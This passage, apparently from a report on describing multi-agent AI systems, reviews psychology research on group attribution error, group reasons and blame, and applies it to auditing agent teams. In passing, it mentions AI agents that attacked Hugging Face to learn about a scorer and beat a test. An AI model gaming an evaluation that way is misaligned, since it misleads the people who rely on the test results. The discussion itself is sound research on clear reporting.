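Researchers could build a harder benchmark by planting a difference in organisation instead of an error. For example, only some of the sepsis teams had a safety lead, so they could give a method transcripts from teams with and without one and check whether it identifies the missing role or just a coder as responsible.

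## What do people conclude from an account of a group?

Even if a method correctly identifies the missing safety lead, people who read the report often draw conclusions that aren't in it. For example, if readers learn that a group of agents decided to hold back a software update, they may assume that most of the agents opposed the update. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference about human groups since the 1980s.

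### From a decision to the members' attitudes

Suppose 100 agents vote on whether to sell a stock, and 57 vote yes. They sell if a sale needs 50% support, but not if it needs 67%. The agents have the same views in both cases, yet a reader who sees only the decision will probably draw different conclusions about the agents in each case.

In 1985, Scott Allison and David Messick described the *group attribution error*, the tendency to infer members' attitudes from a group's decision even when the decision process doesn't support the inference. The inference is sound if we know only that a simple majority approved a proposal, since a typical member then probably supported it. It is an error if one leader decided alone, or if we already know the vote, since the threshold for approval then adds no information about anyone's attitude.

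In experiments by Allison and Messick, summarised in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Group-Serving Biases* (2016), participants inferred group members' attitudes from the group's decision. When a community made a decision about water conservation laws, participants assumed that its members agreed, however the community had reached the decision. The methods ranged from a leader acting alone to a vote by over 90% of the population. In another experiment, participants judged jurors' attitudes more by the jury's decision than by the jurors' individual views.

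Another experiment concerned a national leader who either established or broke off relations with another country. Participants thought a typical citizen of the leader's country felt more positive about the other country if the leader had established relations. The effect was much stronger for Soviet citizens than for American or Dutch ones. Since the participants were American, they can't only have been judging foreigners differently from compatriots.

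In 2001, Corneille, Yzerbyt and colleagues tested whether the difference came from threat (*Threat and the Group Attribution Error*). They told Belgian students that members of the Front National, a far-right French party, had voted in a small town on whether to spend public money on security patrols. In every version 57% voted in favour, and the proposal needed either 50% or 67% to pass. To vary how threatening the party seemed, they said that either 4% or 40% of the town supported it.

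In the first study, students rated a typical member's attitude from 1 (very unfavourable to the patrols) to 9 (very favourable). In the second, 1 meant that the member favoured an alternative proposal, a propaganda campaign in a school, and 9 meant that the member favoured the patrols. The last column divides the difference between the means by their pooled standard deviation:

| Study | Threat | Patrols approved | Patrols rejected | Difference | In standard deviations |
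|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 6.12 | 5.93 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1 | High | 7.18 | 5.34 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| 2 | Low | 4.81 | 5.11 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 2 | High | 5.93 | 4.27 | 1.66 | 0.86 |

Under high threat, the decision rule had a large effect on what students thought the members wanted, but under low threat it made no clear difference. Corneille and colleagues also asked the students to recall the level of support, the threshold and the result, and excluded anyone who got one wrong. The students in the analysis therefore made the error even though they knew the rule, so stating the rule in a report may not be enough to prevent it.

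The studies began with 81 and 83 students, but each table of results covers only 64, ten fewer than should remain after the stated exclusions. With only about 16 students in each condition, the low-threat results don't rule out a moderate effect. The researchers also conclude that students under high threat thought the members preferred the propaganda campaign after the patrols failed. The mean of 4.27 is below the midpoint of 5, but chance could easily explain the gap, given a standard deviation of 2.34 and only 15 students.

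Conditions other than threat also affect the error. According to Corneille and colleagues, an earlier study found a strong error when a decision had little personal relevance for participants and no error when it had a lot. They tentatively suggest that people reason more carefully when a result affects them directly, but less carefully when a group opposes their values. Other follow-up work found that the error tends to disappear when people judge their own group, perhaps because they pay more attention to the rules that constrained the group.

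People also misjudge how much support a decision had. In *The Belief in Majority Determination of Group Decision Outcomes*, Allison (1995) reports that people surveyed shortly after the 1992 US presidential election thought, on average, that Bill Clinton had won 51.8% of the vote. He had won 43%, in a race with three main candidates. Seven months later, the average estimate had risen to 56.8%. An account that gives only the option a group chose may therefore leave readers with an impression of consensus that grows over time.

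People also make the same error in the other direction, from one member to the group. In a 1980 experiment that Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes, students read about one welfare recipient or one prison guard and then judged the group as a whole. They generalised from the individual even when the researchers had told them that the person wasn't typical. Readers of a report that quotes one memorable agent may do the same, even if the report warns that other agents behaved differently.

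### Reasons and background causes

An account can explain what a group did by giving the group's reasons or by describing what caused those reasons. If agents held back an update because they thought it would break something, that belief is a *reason*. If they held it back because their training had made them cautious, the training is part of the *causal history* of their reasons. Malle (2010) explains in *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents* that a reason must be something the agent considered and treated as grounds for acting. Someone who says that Kim didn't vote because Kim is lazy doesn't mean that Kim thought, "I am lazy; therefore I shouldn't vote."

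Whether a group can have a reason depends on how it acts. Malle distinguishes *aggregate groups*, whose members do the same thing independently ("Many New Yorkers went to the exhibition"), from *jointly acting groups*, whose members deliberate and decide together ("the art club went to the exhibition"). Malle also requires a procedure for reaching the group's view. If a department chair says that the faculty like one job candidate better, a dean may reasonably ask whether they voted or the chair is just reporting a general preference.

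With such a procedure, a group can intend something that most of its members would have rejected. In Malle's example, a six-person committee votes separately on whether to hire now, who the best candidate is, and whether that person is available. All three votes pass, although four members each disagree with one step and would not have made the offer on their own. This is the discursive dilemma again, in a group that votes on the reasons. Malle would say that the committee does intend to hire, but a reader would be wrong to infer that most members wanted to make the offer.

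Matthew O'Laughlin and Malle ran three experiments on how people explain the actions of individuals and groups. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them a question such as "Why did Nina use drugs?" or "Why did the high school seniors use drugs?", and wrote an answer. The table shows reasons as a percentage of all explanations that gave either reasons or causal history:

| Study | Individuals | Aggregate groups | Jointly acting groups |
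|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 56% | Not tested |
| 2 | 71% | 62% | 81% |
| 3 | 66% | 46% | 86% |

People gave fewer reasons when explaining the behaviour of aggregate groups than when explaining that of individuals. Malle suggests this is because the members may have many different reasons, so it is simpler to cite a background factor they share. Citing a shared factor would also be sensible in reports on AI agents that work separately.

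More surprisingly, people gave even more reasons for jointly acting groups than for individuals. Malle proposes that people may see such groups as "hyperagents", with especially strong and deliberate intentions, because joint planning makes them recognisable as groups. Alternatively, people may have fewer background causes to choose from, since a group such as a committee has no childhood and often no obvious personality. The percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

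Malle warns that people can exploit this tendency to make a group seem more menacing, as in propaganda about a tightly organised enemy. Writers of reports about AI could easily do the same by accident. The agents in the naming game never made a joint decision about which letter to use, so writing "the population wanted M" would attribute to them a shared intention they didn't have.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify, because they exchanged messages but only a minority mentioned an assignment or a division of labour when they joined. Saying that "the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer" makes it sound as if they had all agreed on a plan. Saying that "many agents joined, most of them mainly to learn about the scorer" gives the same motive without implying that.

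### Groups seem less consistent than individuals

People don't assume that every group thinks alike. Susskind, Maurer and colleagues, in *Perceiving Individuals and Groups*, found that they usually expect less unity from a group than from one person. In the first of two experiments, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara read the same 16 actions, such as winning a chess tournament or going to two parties. The researchers attributed them to one person, to members of a close group of friends, or to randomly selected students. The participants then rated traits such as intelligence and sociability from 1 to 7:

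| | One person | Friends | Random students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trait rating | 5.98 | 5.29 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in the ratings | 5.54 | 5.23 | 4.21 |
| Time to answer a trait question | 4.7 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Perceived unity | 6.00 | 4.06 | 4.03 |

The participants drew their strongest and fastest conclusions about a single person. They were almost as confident about the friends, although they considered the friends hardly more unified than the random students. The friends were only an acquainted group, since each action came from a different member and none was joint. These results are therefore compatible with those of O'Laughlin and Malle, whose participants saw strong intentions in groups that acted jointly.

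The second experiment tested how people react to surprising behaviour. The researchers told 133 students that a person or group was, for example, very intelligent, and then gave them six actions that fitted this description and three that didn't. The students wrote a continuation for each sentence. The table shows how often the continuation gave a cause ("because his opponent was sick") or just added information ("and then went out to celebrate"):

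| Target | Action | Gave a cause | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Expected | 40% | 59% |
| One person | Unexpected | 46% | 37% |
| Group | Expected | 40% | 59% |
| Group | Unexpected | 36% | 47% |

Most of the remaining continuations changed the meaning of the action, for instance by saying it happened in a dream. Students explained a person's unexpected actions more often than a group's. The difference between the two patterns was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .06), so the result needs replication.

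If people expect less consistency from a group than from an individual, someone who reads a merged log may be less likely to investigate an odd action than someone who reads one agent's log. This lower expectation can be reasonable, because two people can behave differently without either being inconsistent. It is less reasonable for copies of one model with the same instructions, because a difference in their behaviour may mean that they saw different things.

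### Group minds and blame

The way a report describes a group can also affect whom readers hold responsible. Waytz and Young (2011) found that when people attribute more of a mind to a group, they consider it more cohesive and more responsible for its collective actions, but they attribute less of a mind to its members. A sentence like "The team chose to save money" could therefore draw attention away from the manager who divided up the work and from the individual coders.

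*The Group Knobe Effect* found that people were more willing to say that a group intended a side effect of its actions when the effect was bad than when it was good. They also assigned blame for bad side effects more readily than praise for good ones. Readers of a report on the sepsis programs might conclude that the team meant to let patients go untreated, even though the evidence points mainly to a check that nobody ran.

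These reactions don't show whether a group is an agent. A group could fail Jørgensen and colleagues' test of agency and still seem to readers to have a mind of its own.

### How far this applies to AI agents

All of these experiments were about human groups, and most of the participants in the studies described in detail were students. These experiments are a good reason to test accounts of AI agents for the same misunderstandings, but we can't use them to predict how common those misunderstandings will be.

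Many of the findings arguably apply to artificial agents too. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) cites de Graaf and Malle's view that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the same terms they use for human behaviour. If so, readers should also expect reasons from a team of agents and see intentions in its decisions. Miller adds that people seldom want every cause of an event, and that statistics don't satisfy them without an underlying cause. Readers may then find "About 60 of 100 agents mainly wanted information about the scorer" harder to remember than "the agents wanted to beat the test", although the first statement is more accurate.

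The group attribution error might be smaller or larger for AI. Copies of one model often share a tendency, so readers who infer that the members of a group are alike will be right more often about copies than about voters. But readers who know that the agents are copies may be too sure of this and overlook differences that come from the agents' memories or roles. People who feel threatened by AI might also react as the Belgian students did to the stronger party. An experiment could settle much of this by giving readers the 57% vote with both thresholds and describing the voters as either people or AI agents.

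### Does it help to explain the rule?

Group recommender systems offer a more direct test of explaining how a group result came about. These programs combine several people's preferences to suggest something for them to do together, such as a film to watch. Here are three friends' ratings of two films:

| | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film X | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
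| Film Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A system that uses the average recommends Film X, while one that uses the *least misery* rule, which protects the least satisfied member, recommends Film Y. The second system could show the explanation "We chose Film Y because nobody in your group dislikes it."

In 2019, Thi Ngoc Trang Tran and colleagues compared explanations based on different rules. Those that took account of the preferences of all or most members did best on perceived fairness, perceived consensus and satisfaction. People who thought a recommendation was fairer also tended to be more satisfied with it. But a comparison like this can't show whether people liked the explanation or the rule it described. Someone who approves of the explanation "nobody dislikes it" may just approve of the rule, which is to avoid films that anyone dislikes.

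To separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the recommendation itself, researchers have to show the same recommendation with and without its explanation. Francesco Barile and colleagues did this in two later experiments, with 399 and 288 participants. The choice of rule affected perceived fairness, perceived consensus and satisfaction, but adding an explanation of the rule had no benefit in either experiment. The best rule also depended on how much the group's members agreed.

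This makes sense for the three friends, because telling Friend 3 that Film X has the highest average doesn't make it a better film for Friend 3. An operator who dislikes the result of a vote among agents may likewise be no happier after learning how the system counted the votes.

These experiments measured people's opinions of a recommendation, so they don't show that explaining a rule is useless. An auditor needs the rule to work out what a result implies about the agents, whether or not the explanation makes the result seem fairer. A better test for an audit would be to ask readers how many agents supported the decision, or what would have happened under another threshold.

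### Watching a swarm

A display for operators of robot swarms can similarly show every robot's position, or replace the robots with one symbol that shows the state of the whole group. In 2021, Karina Roundtree, Julie Adams and colleagues compared these two displays for people supervising simulated robot collectives remotely. Overall performance was better with the group-level display and depended less on the operators' individual abilities.

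This evidence is closer to AI agents than the studies of voters and committees, but the collectives were swarms in which the state of the whole mattered more than the work of any one robot. A symbol that shows a team as "90% operational" doesn't show which members have failed, so the result may not apply to a team with a single courier or a single Coder, whose failure would stop everything.

Performance on the group's task also can't show everything an operator understood. Operators may guide a swarm to the right place without noticing that several robots have stopped, if the others can complete the task. A fuller test would stop the simulation at intervals and ask operators about the group and its members, such as where the swarm is heading and which robots aren't following it. In their studies of merged task summaries, Boggess and colleagues asked about the order of tasks and who did them,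 but not about robots that had failed.
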